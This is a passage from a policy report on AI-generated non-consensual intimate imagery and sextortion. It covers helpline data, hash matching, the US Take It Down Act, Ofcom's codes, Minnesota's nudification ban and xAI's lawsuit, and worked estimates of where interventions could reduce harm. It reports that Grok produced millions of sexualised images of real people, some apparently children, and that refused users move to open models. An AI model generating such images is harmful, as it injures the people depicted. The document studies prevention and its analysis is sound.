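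These figures mix real and synthetic images, and so do the helpline's. Almost 12 per cent of the women who contacted the helpline directly in 2025 were facing threats to share their images, and another 7.5 per cent feared that their images would be shared. Among men, 53.3 per cent contacted it about financial sextortion, in which a criminal gang typically records a sexual video call and demands money. The helpline logged 1,059 such cases, which made up 24 per cent of its direct contacts and were more than sixteen times the number of reports about synthetic images.

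Umbach, Henry and Shelby note that blackmailers once had to coerce people into sending real intimate pictures and can now generate fake ones with AI. Some make threats without having any image at all. Policing Insight mentions threats to share images that don't exist, and in the 2026 survey 0.3 per cent of respondents admitted threatening someone with an altered image they had never made. Such threats are believable because people know how easily the image could be made. Safeguards in the generator can't stop them because nobody requests an image, and hash matching can't because there is no image to hash.

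Hash lists can weaken some threats. The helpline referred 988 of its 2025 cases, or 22.5 per cent, to StopNCII. A woman who still has the photograph she sent a partner can submit its hash before he posts anything. A woman threatened with a synthetic image can submit a hash only if the blackmailer has sent her the image, and he can then generate a different one. A hash also doesn't help if he plans to send the picture directly to her mother.

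### What circulation adds

The case for acting at the later stage rests on victims' accounts of what happened when images spread and when they didn't. In the ten-country survey, 61.4 per cent of victims reported at least one kind of harm from their most significant experience, most often to their mental health. The researchers coded 274 written answers from people who had chosen "other" when asked about harms. Of these, 74 per cent described no impact, and a common reason was that nobody had distributed the images. One young Mexican woman wrote that nothing had come out online or among her relatives.

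This is evidence that keeping an image from spreading can spare people a great deal of harm, but it comes from an unusual group. The questionnaire had no "no impact" option, so people who were unaffected had to choose "other". Most of the experiences also involved real images, and the percentages for harm combine all five types of abuse. One Polish woman whose images stayed private was still terrified that the material would reach more people.

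Once images circulate, they can keep reappearing. In 2025 the helpline reported 20,841 images for that year's clients. Of these, 98.9 per cent were of women, an average of 10.9 images per woman. General pornography sites made up 26.8 per cent of the places where images had appeared. Mortimer takes this as a sign that copies spread across many platforms and must be reported repeatedly. She told Forensic Focus that for victims of recirculating images "there is no end". A woman whose topless pictures were on such sites told the BBC that when a man smiles at her in the street, she wonders whether he has seen them (BBC's *Revenge porn victim 'constantly paranoid' after topless images shared online*).

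A victim's fear doesn't depend on whether a new copy appeared that day, so no filter can remove it entirely. But when a platform blocks a copy, she doesn't have to find and report it, and her colleagues or future employers won't see it. Private channels such as email and direct messages made up 19.6 per cent of the helpline's recorded locations, and hash matching cannot reach many of those.

Removal on request reaches fewer people than these numbers suggest, because many victims don't ask for it. In the ten-country survey, 38.8 per cent had reported their experience to the police, a support agency, a website or a search engine, and 36.3 per cent of those wanted the imagery taken down. So only about one victim in seven had made a formal report at least partly to get the imagery removed. Some had nothing to remove, like the Dutch woman who said, "Nothing was ever posted online, so I couldn't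 do anything."

Another 30.9 per cent of the adults had told nobody. Among the Australian teenagers, more than a third of victims had told nobody, and 13.2 per cent had told a helpline or a professional such as a teacher, doctor or police officer, according to Kate Chaney's *AI now used in one in four cases* (2026). Education Week (2025) reports a lower figure from Thorn's survey, in which 16 per cent of young people targeted by a deepfake sought no support. That result comes from a small number of victims, all of whom knew about the image. Of those who did seek support, 60 per cent had reported the image online or blocked the person who made it, but blocking stops contact without removing the image.

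## What regulators concluded and what the law now requires

In the United States, the Take It Down Act requires platforms to remove an intimate image within 48 hours of a valid request from the victim, along with any known identical copies. President Trump signed the act on 19 May 2025, and platforms had a year to prepare for the removal rules. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the country's consumer-protection agency, has enforced them since 19 May 2026. Platforms that break the rules risk a penalty of up to $53,088 per violation. The rules apply equally to real images and to synthetic ones, which the FTC (2026) calls "digital forgeries".

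### Making a removal request

The TAKE IT DOWN Act covers websites and apps that serve the public and mainly carry material from their users. It also covers any whose regular business includes publishing non-consensual intimate images. Email services and broadband providers fall outside it, according to *May 19 Deadline for TAKE IT DOWN Act Compliance*, a note from the law firm Wiley.

Orrick's *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026) lists four things that Anna's request would need: a signature, enough information to find the picture, a brief statement that she believes in good faith it is non-consensual, and her contact details. Someone she authorises can sign for her. She doesn't need to have a copy of the picture, which StopNCII would require. The FTC also tells platforms to accept requests from people without an account. The list does not include official identification, which X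 requested on its nudity form in the audit by Li, Zhang and colleagues.

The FTC also wants platforms to number each request and explain any refusal. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, gave similar advice in letters to 15 large companies, including Meta, TikTok and X, shortly before the deadline. Wiley notes that some of this advice goes beyond the text of the Act, so a platform that ignores it is not necessarily breaking the law.

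### Identical copies and similar pictures

Under the Act, Anna doesn't have to report each duplicate separately. The platform must make reasonable efforts to find and remove known identical copies, but Orrick counts this duty among the parts of the law that remain uncertain.

On the narrowest reading, two copies are identical only if the files match bit for bit, so a platform could search with a cryptographic hash and miss every recompressed copy. On a broader reading, copies are identical if they look the same to a person, and finding them requires a perceptual hash. A cropped screenshot or a copy with a caption across it is harder to classify on either reading. A second picture that Ben generates from the same birthday photograph isn't a copy, so Anna would have to report it separately.

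The duty also covers only existing copies. In its guide for businesses, the FTC says platforms must find and remove these copies within 48 hours, but it only asks platforms to "consider" hashing to stop removed pictures from reappearing. It also suggests that they share their hashes with StopNCII or, for images of minors, with NCMEC's Take It Down service. If a stranger posts Anna's picture again a week after the forum removed it, she may have to file a new request.

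### The FTC's first months

On the day enforcement began, the FTC (2026) opened a website for complaints about platforms that ignore valid removal requests or offer no way to make one. The next day it sent warning letters to 12 companies that run nudification services. In the letter, *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2026), the FTC told each company that it appeared to be a covered platform and seemed to have no process for requesting removal, and asked for a reply within 48 hours. The letter was not a formal finding that the company had broken the law.

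The alleged violation was the lack of a removal process, not the production of the images. A service could apparently resolve that complaint by adding a request form while continuing to make fake nude images of women. The form would do little for Anna, who doesn't know which service Ben used and at first doesn't know the picture exists.

The FTC does not appear to have brought a case under the Act yet, which would mean that no court has ruled in an FTC case on what "identical" or "reasonable efforts" requires. On 23 September the agency was still explaining how to complain about a platform that had missed the deadline, in its *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026). Six months without a case doesn't show that platforms are complying, since investigations take time and are usually confidential at first.

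### Wrongful removal

People can abuse removal requests, just as they can add false entries to a hash list. The required signature, contact details and good-faith statement may discourage some false requests. But the platform has only two days to decide, and it risks much more by leaving a picture up than by removing it. According to Mondaq, a safe harbour protects platforms from liability when they remove a picture in good faith, even if it later proves lawful.

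Suppose a moderator thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that a reported picture is abusive. If the FTC penalised every violation in full, leaving it up would have an expected cost of 0.05 × $53,088, or about $2,650, while removing it would cost almost nothing. The FTC will presumably pursue only a small share of violations, so the real expected cost is far lower, but the platform still has an incentive to remove the picture.

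Defenders of the safe harbour can reply that moderators would act more slowly if they feared being sued over each removal, and that victims are harmed while a platform investigates. That is a good reason to remove doubtful pictures before investigating them, provided the people who posted them can then appeal. The FTC's business guide does not mention such an appeal.

### Britain's hash-matching measure

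British regulators have gone further in dealing with copies of images. Ofcom's *Detecting intimate image abuse* (2026), published on 18 May, recommends that certain services compare pictures with a hash list at least as good as StopNCII's. The recommendation is part of Ofcom's codes of practice under the Online Safety Act 2023. The codes are not binding in themselves, but a company that follows them counts as having met the corresponding legal duties, and one that chooses another method must show that it works as well. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Explanatory memorandum* (2026) adds that courts must take the codes into account where relevant.

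The measure covers services at high risk of intimate image abuse if they are mainly pornographic, store or share files, or have more than 700,000 monthly UK users. It also covers large services at medium risk, and a parallel measure covers search engines. Neither measure covers a general discussion forum with 200,000 monthly UK users, even one at high risk, although the Act's general duties still apply to it. The Domestic Abuse Commissioner's *DAC Response to Ofcom Additional Safety Measures Consultation* (2025) had asked for enforceable minimum standards for every provider, including small ones.

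The measure settles several points that the American law leaves open. Platforms should use perceptual hashes, and may use cryptographic ones only for video, when their hash list doesn't allow perceptual ones. This exception matters because StopNCII uses MD5, a cryptographic hash, for videos. Platforms should check the pictures they already hold within a reasonable time, and new ones before British users can see them or as soon as practicable afterwards.

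The measure could also help victims who have no copy to hash. A platform that learns of an abusive image missing from its hash list should take reasonable steps to have the hash added. If Anna reported the picture to one covered platform, others using the same list could block it. SWGfL proposed a similar exchange.

### Checking matches before removal

About 50 organisations and individuals commented on Ofcom's proposal. Several worried that unverified hashes, which include most of the hashes victims submit to StopNCII, could lead platforms to flag harmless pictures.

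Ofcom responded with a rule that a covered platform should treat the first match to a hash as grounds for suspicion and review the picture. This applies, for example, when a person hashes their own picture and a copy turns up on the platform. If the picture is abusive, the platform may remove later matches to the same hash automatically, as long as it has good reason to trust its system. If the platform changes its match threshold, the next match counts as a first match again, because a looser threshold can match pictures that the old one excluded.

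A harmless beach photo may match a listed picture that really is abusive because the two happen to look alike, and deleting that picture's entry would leave the victim unprotected. When a perceptual match turns out to be harmless, a platform should therefore have the entry removed only if the two hashes are identical or it has another good reason to think the listed picture is harmless.

Ofcom sets no figure for recall or precision, so each platform must choose its own balance between the two, considering how common abusive images are on its service and what share of its matches are false. It must record its reasoning and review the balance at least every six months. A fixed figure would be easier to enforce, but the same match limit produces very different precision on a pornography site and on a site for family photos.

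Ofcom's *Draft Guidance on appropriate proportion of human review* (2026) recommends that moderators check more of a platform's matches if it uses a loose matching threshold or unverified hashes, unless other software confirms the matches. They can check fewer if the system has proved reliable and the checks would delay removal. The platform should also consider how a mistake would affect the person who posted the picture, including any loss of income, and how quickly it could restore the picture.

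The guidance also says that good quality control will probably involve looking at pictures the system missed, such as those that users reported. Outsiders lack this information about StopNCII's members. The guidance does not ask platforms to publish what they find, although the Domestic Abuse Commissioner had wanted auditable public data on how well safety measures work.

### How strong Ofcom's evidence is

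Ofcom concluded that hash matching is effective at detecting intimate images shared without consent, and that wider use would "materially reduce" their prevalence on the services concerned. But according to the government memorandum, robust quantitative evidence is lacking, and Ofcom generally did not put a monetary value on the benefits to victims, though it gave them great weight.

Ofcom's conclusion is therefore partly a judgement. Laboratory tests support the narrower claim that perceptual hashes recognise lightly altered copies, but they don't measure how many views a platform prevents or how many users take a blocked picture elsewhere. The memorandum makes a stronger case that complaints alone could not deal with the problem, even if platforms responded properly to every one. The ten-country survey supports this, since only about one victim in seven had made a formal report at least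 partly to have imagery removed.

Ofcom expects its detection measure to make a difference together with a ban on nudification tools and a British 48-hour removal rule (*Platforms should use detection technology to stop spread of illegal intimate images*, 2026). It plans to consult by the end of 2026 on changing its codes to reflect the removal rule. If several rules take effect at around the same time, it will be hard to tell which caused any later fall in abuse.

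### Enforcement since September

Ofcom (2026) gave companies until 30 September to have hash matching or something equally effective in place. Fines for breaking the underlying duties can reach 10 per cent of worldwide annual revenue. On 9 September, Ofcom opened an enforcement programme for the highest-risk services, focusing first on pornography and instant messaging.

By 26 October, Ofcom had contacted 25 high-risk services and was investigating the providers of two adult sites, according to its *Enforcement programme into measures being taken by services* (2026). It withheld their names because of the nature of the sites. Several of the 25 services had taken steps to comply and were introducing StopNCII's hashes, so the measure had already brought in companies that had not joined voluntarily.

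Several services blocked visitors from the UK instead. This makes a British victim's colleagues less likely to come across her picture, but it also makes it harder for her to check whether the picture is still there. People outside the UK, and anyone in the UK who disguises their location, can still see it. Ofcom says it is monitoring these blocks. Counting them as successes would overstate what the measure has achieved, because the sites may not have removed anything.

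### Encrypted and private services

The hash-matching measure applies only to content that users communicate publicly, and only where matching is technically feasible. It doesn't require encrypted messengers to weaken their encryption or scan private conversations. It also doesn't cover the group chat where Ben's six friends received the picture, whether or not that chat is encrypted. Ofcom's focus on instant messaging probably concerns public channels and large open groups, though the Act's broader duties may reach further.

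In a briefing, the Open Rights Group (2025), a British digital-rights organisation, raised a similar privacy concern about the measure's effect on file-storage services. Because the measure applies only to public content, it should exclude a private folder of holiday photos, but it may cover a folder that anyone can open through a public link.

In the United States, the FTC lists messaging among the services the Take It Down Act can cover. If a recipient reports a picture in an encrypted chat, the operator cannot search other people's conversations for copies. It may not have to try, because the Act requires "reasonable efforts", but no court has yet interpreted this point either.

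### Stricter rules for images of children

On 16 November Ofcom announced further decisions, mostly about children. Ofcom's *Additional Safety Measures* (2025) recommends that certain services use software to detect previously unidentified CSAM. It also extends hash matching for CSAM to more services, including pornography sites that carry users' uploads, and recommends banning users who generate, share or upload child sexual abuse content. The measures still have to pass through Parliament.

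Software that looks for previously unseen CSAM could catch a new synthetic image on its first upload. This would be harder with images of adults, because the software cannot detect consent. Ofcom plans to consult in spring 2027 on software that detects a wider range of harms.

### Laws against nudification tools

Hash matching can't help Anna before the picture exists, and lawmakers have begun to regulate the tools as well. Ofcom reports in its May statement that the British Parliament has chosen to criminalise making and supplying AI tools capable of producing intimate images. That description could cover any capable image generator, so the offence's effect on general-purpose models will depend on how the statute defines such a tool. The European Union's 2026 amendment to its AI Act also includes a ban on nudification. Negotiators agreed on the amendment on 7 May, according to Tech Jacks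 Solutions.

Minnesota's law was the first to be publicly tested in court. In February, three women told legislators that a man they knew and trusted had made sexual images of them and dozens of others. One said he had taken a family photo from her private Facebook account. Legislators passed the bill by 197 votes to 1, the governor signed it on 7 May, and it took effect on 1 August.

Minnesota's law forbids offering a website, app or other service to "nudify" an image, or nudifying one on a user's behalf. It also bans advertising such services, according to the Minnesota House of Representatives. People shown in the images can sue for up to three times their actual damages, plus punitive damages. The state attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $500,000 for each unlawful access, download or use. Unlike a rule that requires platforms to remove images, the law can apply to an image that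 someone makes and never shares.

The law exempts tools that require technical skill from the user (Minnesota House Research Department, 2026). This protects ordinary photo editors, which a skilled person could already use to fake a nude. It might also protect the publishers of some open-weight models, since installing and adapting a model takes more effort than visiting a website. If so, the law would mostly affect tools for people like Ben, and more skilled users on 4chan would keep the models they already have.

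### The challenge from xAI

xAI sued on 27 July, five days before the law took effect. It argues that the law violates the First Amendment, the constitutional protection of free speech, because it covers far more than fake nudes. According to Gizmodo, its examples include shirtless men, people in swimwear, and a satirical picture of two politicians as sumo wrestlers. It also objects to the size of the penalties. TechSpot reports its calculation that a company whose users made 100,000 such images could owe $50 billion, which is the maximum penalty multiplied by 100,000.

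The objection about swimwear comes from the law's definition of nudifying a picture, which is altering or generating it so that it shows an intimate part of an identifiable person that the original did not show, realistically enough that a reasonable person would believe the part belongs to the person depicted. The law takes the meaning of "intimate part" from the state's sexual-assault statute, where the term includes the inner thigh, buttocks and breast. A realistic picture of a woman in a bikini could therefore qualify. Women whom Grok undressed down to a bikini might welcome that, but the definition does not mention consent, so it could also affect a clothes shop that lets customers see themselves in its swimwear.

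xAI is not alone in objecting to the law. In *The Worst Person You Know Just Filed A Good First Amendment Lawsuit*, Masnick (2026) condemns nudification apps and Grok's pictures but considers the law badly drafted and far too broad.

In its *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to X.AI’s Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026), the Minnesota Attorney General's Office argues that xAI must show that the law's unconstitutional uses outweigh its legitimate ones, because the company is challenging the whole law before anyone has enforced it. In the state's view, a few awkward examples would not be enough. The state also argues that any free-speech interest belongs to Grok's users, not to xAI, and that the company can avoid penalties by adjusting its tool.

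Judge Donovan Frank refused on 4 September to suspend the law while the case continues. xAI had to show that it would otherwise suffer harm that the court could not repair later, and the judge found that it had not shown this, partly because it had waited almost three months to sue. He also found that the balance of harms "tips steeply in favor of the State", as the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban* (2026) reports. According to MLex's *xAI loses bid to block Minnesota's AI nudification law* (2026), he did not decide whether the law violates the First Amendment, so the objection about its breadth remains unresolved.

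Ticong (2026) reports in *Minnesota’s AI ‘Nudification’ Law Already Changed Grok* that Grok had changed in Minnesota before the ruling. This suggests that a large penalty can influence a hosted service within weeks. It doesn't show that fewer people in Minnesota obtained synthetic images, because they could have used another service.

A narrower law could keep much of this deterrent. Legislators could exempt pictures made with the consent of the person shown and limit "intimate part" to nudity, but the second change would exclude most of the bikini pictures that caused the outcry over Grok.

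### Investigations and lawsuits over Grok

Existing laws also apply to what Grok produced. In January 2026, Ofcom opened a formal investigation of X under the Online Safety Act, and the European Commission opened one under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms.

Victims have also gone to court themselves. Minnesota's brief lists a class action by five children in California, two cases brought by families in Arkansas, and a claim by a British member of parliament over fake images of her. According to the brief, SpaceX, which now owns xAI, has set aside more than half a billion dollars for possible losses from these and other claims. Such cases could make a company pay for images its generator produced even where no law specifically bans nudification. But each victim first has to learn that an image exists and which tool made it. The brief cites testimony that more than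 half of victims do not know who the perpetrator is.

Masnick (2026), in *xAI, Which Is Being Sued Over Grok’s CSAM Problem, Sues a User*, reports that several people who used Grok to make CSAM were also arrested, some after reports from X to NCMEC. X could make those reports because the images came from a hosted model, whose operator could connect them to accounts.

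## Comparing the stages: a worked estimate and the points in between

A regulator with a limited budget, or a charity deciding which companies to lobby, has to choose between these safeguards. Nobody has tested them all on the same set of cases, but the formula for generator safeguards can be applied roughly to every stage:

harm prevented = share of cases that pass through the stage × how often the safeguard works there × share of blocked users who do not go elsewhere

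The three quantities multiply, so a high value for one cannot make up for a very low value for another. The simplest approach is to count every image equally at first, then ask how the answer changes if some images do more harm than others.

### What better refusals could have stopped on 4chan

In the 4chan sample that Cui and colleagues collected, the Stable Diffusion family and Flux made 57.7 per cent of the fully generated pictures, and Wan and Hunyuan made 73.8 per cent of the videos. Anyone can download these models. If every company that keeps its model on its own servers had refused every request, those companies could have stopped at most the remainder:

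pictures: 100 − 42.4 − 15.3 = 42.3 per cent

videos: 100 − 66.5 − 7.3 = 26.2 per cent

The remainder may include less common open models, so the real share is probably lower, although the detector's mistakes could push it either way. The figure for pictures also leaves out the 2,363 undressing edits, which the detector could not trace to a model. Even if hosted models made all of those, the limit for the whole collection would be

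(13,539 × 0.423 + 2,363 + 8,203 × 0.262) / 24,105 ≈ 42 per cent

If half of the refused users switched to an open model, refusals would prevent 21 per cent. People who make videos might find it harder to switch than people who make pictures. The video model Wan 2.1 needs 24 gigabytes of graphics memory, three times as much as a common picture model, and Cui and colleagues consider that out of reach for many users.

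The calculation assumes that nudification services carry on as before. Some of them probably run open models on their own servers. They could refuse requests there too, but they make their money from the images.

The 42 per cent is a limit on what better refusals could add to the ones companies already have, not on the total value of refusals. The sample contains only images that somebody managed to make, so it leaves out every attempt that a hosted service had already refused. If existing refusals had prevented another 20,000 images, the sample would look the same.

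### Grok's daily output and the board's

A comparison of daily totals points the other way. Grok posted an estimated 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, and the 4chan sample contains 24,105 items from 41 days:

Grok: 3,000,000 / 11 ≈ 273,000 a day

4chan board: 24,105 / 41 ≈ 590 a day

Grok's rate was more than 460 times the board's. At its rate, the board would need about 14 years to reach 3 million. Even if Grok had made no sexualised images for the rest of the year, its average for the year would have been about 8,200 a day, or 14 times the board's rate.

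The 4chan figures alone are a reason to concentrate on open models, because hosted companies could stop less than half of those images even with perfect refusals, but the daily totals alone are a reason to concentrate on hosted services. This conflict is partly due to differences between the users. Grok drew many casual users, whom a refusal might well have stopped, while most people on the 4chan board have either learned to run a model or gone looking for someone who can. The share of blocked users who don't go elsewhere is therefore probably much higher for Grok.

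The images also differ. The Grok estimate includes people in swimwear, invented people and people who may have asked for pictures of themselves, while the 4chan items are explicit and nearly all show someone real. For the daily harm to be equal, the average 4chan item would have to be about 460 times as harmful as the average Grok image, as it would be if one Grok image in 460 did as much harm as a typical 4chan item and the rest did none. About 23,000 of the 3 million Grok images, or one in 130, appeared to show children. Anyone who considers a sexualised picture of a child at least as serious as an explicit fake of an adult should therefore conclude that Grok did more harm per day during the surge. Someone who puts much more weight on nudity could still disagree.

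Adding the two totals would not give a better estimate of the whole problem. The totals are based on different definitions of a sexual image and cover different weeks, and users may have reposted some of Grok's images on 4chan. Grok's 3 million images would also make up 99.2 per cent of the sum, so the sum would barely differ from the Grok estimate.

Both counts also leave out most of what nudification services produce. 404 Media's *New Research Shows Deepfake Harassment Tools Spread on Social Media* reports that the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD) found 31 websites with tools for making synthetic intimate images, which received a combined 21 million visits a month, or about 700,000 a day. Nobody knows how many visits end with a finished image. If one in a hundred did (an invented figure), these sites would make 7,000 images a day, about 12 times as many as the board. In a year they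 would make 2.6 million, close to Grok's total for 11 days, with far less publicity.

The 4chan and Grok figures are easier to reconcile if we consider how many requests a service already refuses. When a popular hosted service carries out plain requests to undress people, adding refusals can prevent many images. Suppose Grok had refused 90 per cent of the requests behind its 273,000 daily images, and 80 per cent of the refused users had succeeded elsewhere. It would still have prevented about 49,000 images a day. A service that already refuses most such requests would prevent far fewer images by refusing a few more, and the images that remain come increasingly from tools it doesn't control.

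### Hash matching with invented values

For hash matching, it helps to split the safeguard into three conditions. Anna needs a copy of the picture to hash, the site where someone uploads it has to belong to the scheme, and the uploaded copy has to match the hash:

share of uploads blocked = share of victims who hold a copy × share of uploads that go to member platforms × share of those uploads that match

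There are no good measurements of these shares for synthetic images, so all the values here and in the table are invented. With values of 40, 50 and 80 per cent, the formula gives 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.16, so member platforms would block 16 per cent of uploads. The table changes one value at a time, holding the others fixed.

| Value changed | Low value | Uploads blocked | High value | Uploads blocked |
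|---|---|---|---|---|
| Victim holds a copy | 20% | 8% | 80% | 32% |
| Platform belongs to the scheme | 25% | 8% | 75% | 24% |
| Copy matches the hash | 60% | 12% | 95% | 19% |

Improving the hash helps least in this estimate because matching already has the highest value. Perfect matching alone would raise the result from 16 to only 20 per cent, while having every platform join would raise it to 32 per cent, and every victim having a copy would raise it to 40 per cent. Someone who expects mostly cropped pictures and screenshots would need a much lower starting value for matching, which would give them more reason to invest in better hashes.

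Real photographs and synthetic images also differ most in the first value. With the same platforms and software, members block 36 per cent of uploads if 90 per cent of women who took the picture themselves have a copy, but 4 per cent if only 10 per cent of the people in synthetic images have one.

Protection also varies widely between victims around the 16 per cent average. In the original example, 60 per cent of victims have no copy of the picture, so the list doesn't protect them. For the other 40 per cent, members block 40 per cent of uploads, so if strangers try to post one of these women's pictures ten times, about four attempts fail. Unlike a generator's refusal, which prevents a picture once, a listed hash can keep working for years.

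Ofcom's hash-matching measure could raise two of the three values, because it brings in more platforms and asks them to have missing images added to the list. Suppose the added images covered half of the victims who had no copy, and the additional platforms raised the second value from 50 to 70 per cent. The first value would rise from 40 to 70 per cent, and the result would be 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.8, or 39 per cent, without any improvement in the hash.

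Blocking an upload may not prevent harm, because the uploader can try another site. If half of the blocked uploaders succeeded elsewhere, the original 16 per cent would fall to 8. Hashing also has no effect on images that their makers never share. The three values may depend on one another. A victim is more likely to find and save a picture on a large, well-known platform, which is also more likely to be a member, so multiplying the averages may underestimate the result.

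### What matching costs a platform

Ofcom's *Protecting people from illegal harms online* (2024) contains the most detailed public estimates of what hash matching costs. They are for CSAM rather than the intimate images of adults that the 2026 measure covers, but much of the engineering is the same. Amounts are in 2023 prices.

| Cost to a platform | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Building the system, once | £17,000 | £339,000 |
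| Maintaining it, per year | £4,000 | £85,000 |
| Software, hardware and data, per year | £1,000 | £1 million |

The low estimate for building assumes about two months of work by a software engineer and the same amount of time from other staff, such as lawyers and product managers, all on median British pay. The high estimate assumes 18 months at double that pay: 18 × (£10,051 + £8,782) ≈ £339,000. Ofcom sets maintenance at a quarter of the building cost. The £1 million is a theoretical maximum for a service that reaches the entire UK population.

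A small platform with costs at the bottom of every range would pay about £22,000 in the first year and £5,000 in each later year. Reviewing matches and reporting illegal material would cost extra. Some small members of the Internet Watch Foundation pay as little as £1,040 a year for access to all its technical services, including hash lists, according to its *Ofcom illegal harms consultation response*.

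Some companies told Ofcom that its estimates of labour and maintenance costs were too low, and Google argued that such general estimates could not be reliable. But OnlyFans seems to have paid less. It reported 80 hours of engineering for the first phase of its work with StopNCII. At Ofcom's rates of £31 to £63 an hour, that is about £2,500 to £5,000, less than a third of the lowest estimate for building a system. OnlyFans may have built on software it already had, which any platform that already checks for CSAM could also do.

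Whether the money is well spent depends on how much abuse the platform attracts. A site that pays £5,000 a year spends £100 per abusive upload if it blocks 50, but £5,000 if it blocks only one. Ofcom therefore has good reason to consider both risk and size when deciding which services its 2026 measure covers. High-risk file-sharing services fall under the measure however few users they have. Ofcom had proposed a minimum of 70,000 monthly UK users for such services in its CSAM measure, but dropped the minimum after consultation.

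For CSAM, Ofcom could put a monetary value on only one benefit, a reduction in physical sexual abuse of children, and found that this benefit alone could outweigh the direct costs for many services. That finding doesn't apply to intimate images of adults, where much of the benefit is sparing victims distress and repeated reporting.

Costs on the generator side are harder to compare. Researchers report the computing time needed to train or edit a model, but not the cost of the staff who maintain a hosted service's filters or of losing customers whose requests it wrongly refuses.

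### Eleven places to intervene

Many companies operate between Ben's tool and Anna's forum without ever seeing the picture. Ding and colleagues used more than a hundred sources to map the technologies that support synthetic intimate images, and sorted these technologies into eleven categories with five roles.

| Role | Technologies |
|---|---|
| Creation | Training datasets; generative models; the apps, websites and chatbots that give access to them |
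| Distribution | Channels where people share images |
| Discovery | Communities of makers; search engines; advertising platforms; app stores |
| Infrastructure | Developer platforms; critical service providers, such as web hosts and sign-on services |
| Payment | Payment processors |

How much each actor on the map could achieve depends heavily on the tool. A person who has already downloaded a model can use it without an app store, a web host or a card payment. A nudification service needs customers, servers and a way to get paid, and it loses money whenever one of these is missing. Pressure on the companies in between should therefore mostly affect people like Ben. They may be the majority of users, since Ding and Suresh identified nearly 200 nudification programs and say these let people without technical skills make an image within minutes.

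Ding and colleagues read 63 laws from 44 US states and found that only five explicitly target technology companies or developers. All five apply to creation or distribution, but they differ even where they cover the same technology. Tennessee's law covers tools designed to make such material. Arkansas's law lets the attorney general sue a developer if someone used its image generator to make such material and the developer had no reasonable safeguards. A nudification app that nobody had used yet might therefore break Tennessee's law but not Arkansas's.

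State officials have relied on persuasion with search engines and payment firms. In 2025, 47 state attorneys general wrote to companies including Google, Microsoft, Visa, Mastercard and PayPal, asking them to stop helping people find or pay for these tools.

### App stores, search and advertising

In January 2026 the Tech Transparency Project, an American watchdog group, found 55 apps in Google's store and 47 in Apple's that could undress women in photographs, as Ding and colleagues report. People had downloaded them more than 705 million times, and they had brought in $117 million, part of which went to Google and Apple. The download count doesn't show how many people wanted to undress someone, because the apps may also have many harmless uses. After press coverage, both companies removed dozens of the apps.

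Nobody seems to have measured whether the removals reduced the number of people making images. They make it harder to come across an undressing app while looking for a photo editor, but a determined user can open a website instead. An app store has more influence over a large company that wants to keep its app listed. Apple threatened to remove Grok over sexualised deepfakes, according to a letter that NBC News reported in April 2026, though it isn't clear how much the threat contributed to xAI's restrictions.

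Search engines make the websites easy to find. ISD looked for undressing tools on Google, Yahoo and Bing, and each search returned at least one within the first 20 results. Earlier, independent researcher Genevieve Oh ran 6,000 Google searches about 100 public figures. When she combined a person's name with the word "deepfake", 99.69 per cent of searches had a site with sexual deepfakes on the first page. Some people who make such searches may want news about deepfakes, or want to check whether any depict them.

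Ranking these sites lower in search results would probably reduce visits, but how much depends on how many visitors arrive through search. ISD's *The ecosystem of nonconsensual intimate deepfake tools online* describes using the traffic-analysis company SimilarWeb to find sites with related content, audiences and keywords. The same kind of data could show how visits change after a search engine acts. A search engine could run a better test by hiding the sites in some regions first and comparing visits there with visits elsewhere.

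Advertising reaches people who weren't searching for nudification tools. Indicator found that Meta had run at least 9,156 advertisements for 11 of these tools on Facebook and Instagram since 10 September 2025, bringing Indicator's total for the year to more than 25,000. Meta had sued the company behind one network of such tools by June. The lawsuit may have stopped that advertiser, but it didn't keep others away. Meta could check advertisements before showing them, and an advertisement for a nudification tool is easier to recognise than a non-consensual picture because the advertiser has to tell customers what the tool does.

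Traffic figures roughly indicate the combined effect of these efforts. Ten leading nudification websites had more than 10 million visits in October 2025, 4 per cent more than six months earlier. During those six months MrDeepFakes closed, Civitai removed its variants of real people, and San Francisco's city attorney announced the closure of ten websites. Visits might have grown faster without these measures. Some users of the closed sites may also have moved to the leading ones, so total use could have fallen even as visits to the leading ten rose.

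Indicator's *AI nudifiers pivot to video* describes a growing number of services that now turn one photograph into a short explicit video. Harm could therefore increase even if the number of visits stays steady.

### Hosts, domains and payments

Infrastructure is more concentrated than the services that depend on it. When Indicator audited 85 nudification websites, Amazon and Cloudflare provided hosting or content delivery for 62 of them, and Google's sign-on system let users log in to 53, Ding and colleagues report. A few companies could therefore disrupt most of the market in a day. How long the disruption lasted would depend on how easily the services could find replacements. If Amazon and Cloudflare dropped all 62 sites and 80 per cent of them found another provider, the lasting effect would be

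62/85 × 1 × 0.2 ≈ 15 per cent of the websites

The 80 per cent figure is invented. Losing Google's sign-on would do less damage, because a site can ask customers for an email address and password instead, though this removes some of the convenience that attracts casual users.

Morgan, Farid and Nightingale found similar concentration in a September 2026 study of 88 sites, 38 of them dedicated to synthetic intimate images, with a few infrastructure companies dominant. Lancaster University's *Call for technology providers to take action on AI non-consensual ‘deepfake pornography’* describes the study. A provider can drop one of the 38 dedicated sites without much risk to lawful material. The other 50 are a harder case, because dropping a whole site would also remove its other content. For those, a provider could first demand that the operator remove the abusive images by a deadline.

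MrDeepFakes is the clearest case of a provider ending a site's operation. Its closing notice mentioned data loss as well as the provider's withdrawal. The data loss may help explain why the site didn't reopen elsewhere, and a site with good backups might have returned. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro measured later growth on other forums, which suggests that even a permanent closure may not reduce the total.

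Authorities can also seize a site's domain name. Old links and bookmarks then stop working, and the site loses its place in search results. But the site's files are usually on a server somewhere else, so the operator may be able to return under a new name. Authorities seized domains in June 2026, but there seem to be no public figures on how many visitors the sites lost or how many sites came back at new addresses, so the number of domains seized doesn't show how much harm was prevented. Arresting the operator or taking the servers would be harder to recover from, but often requires cooperation between countries.

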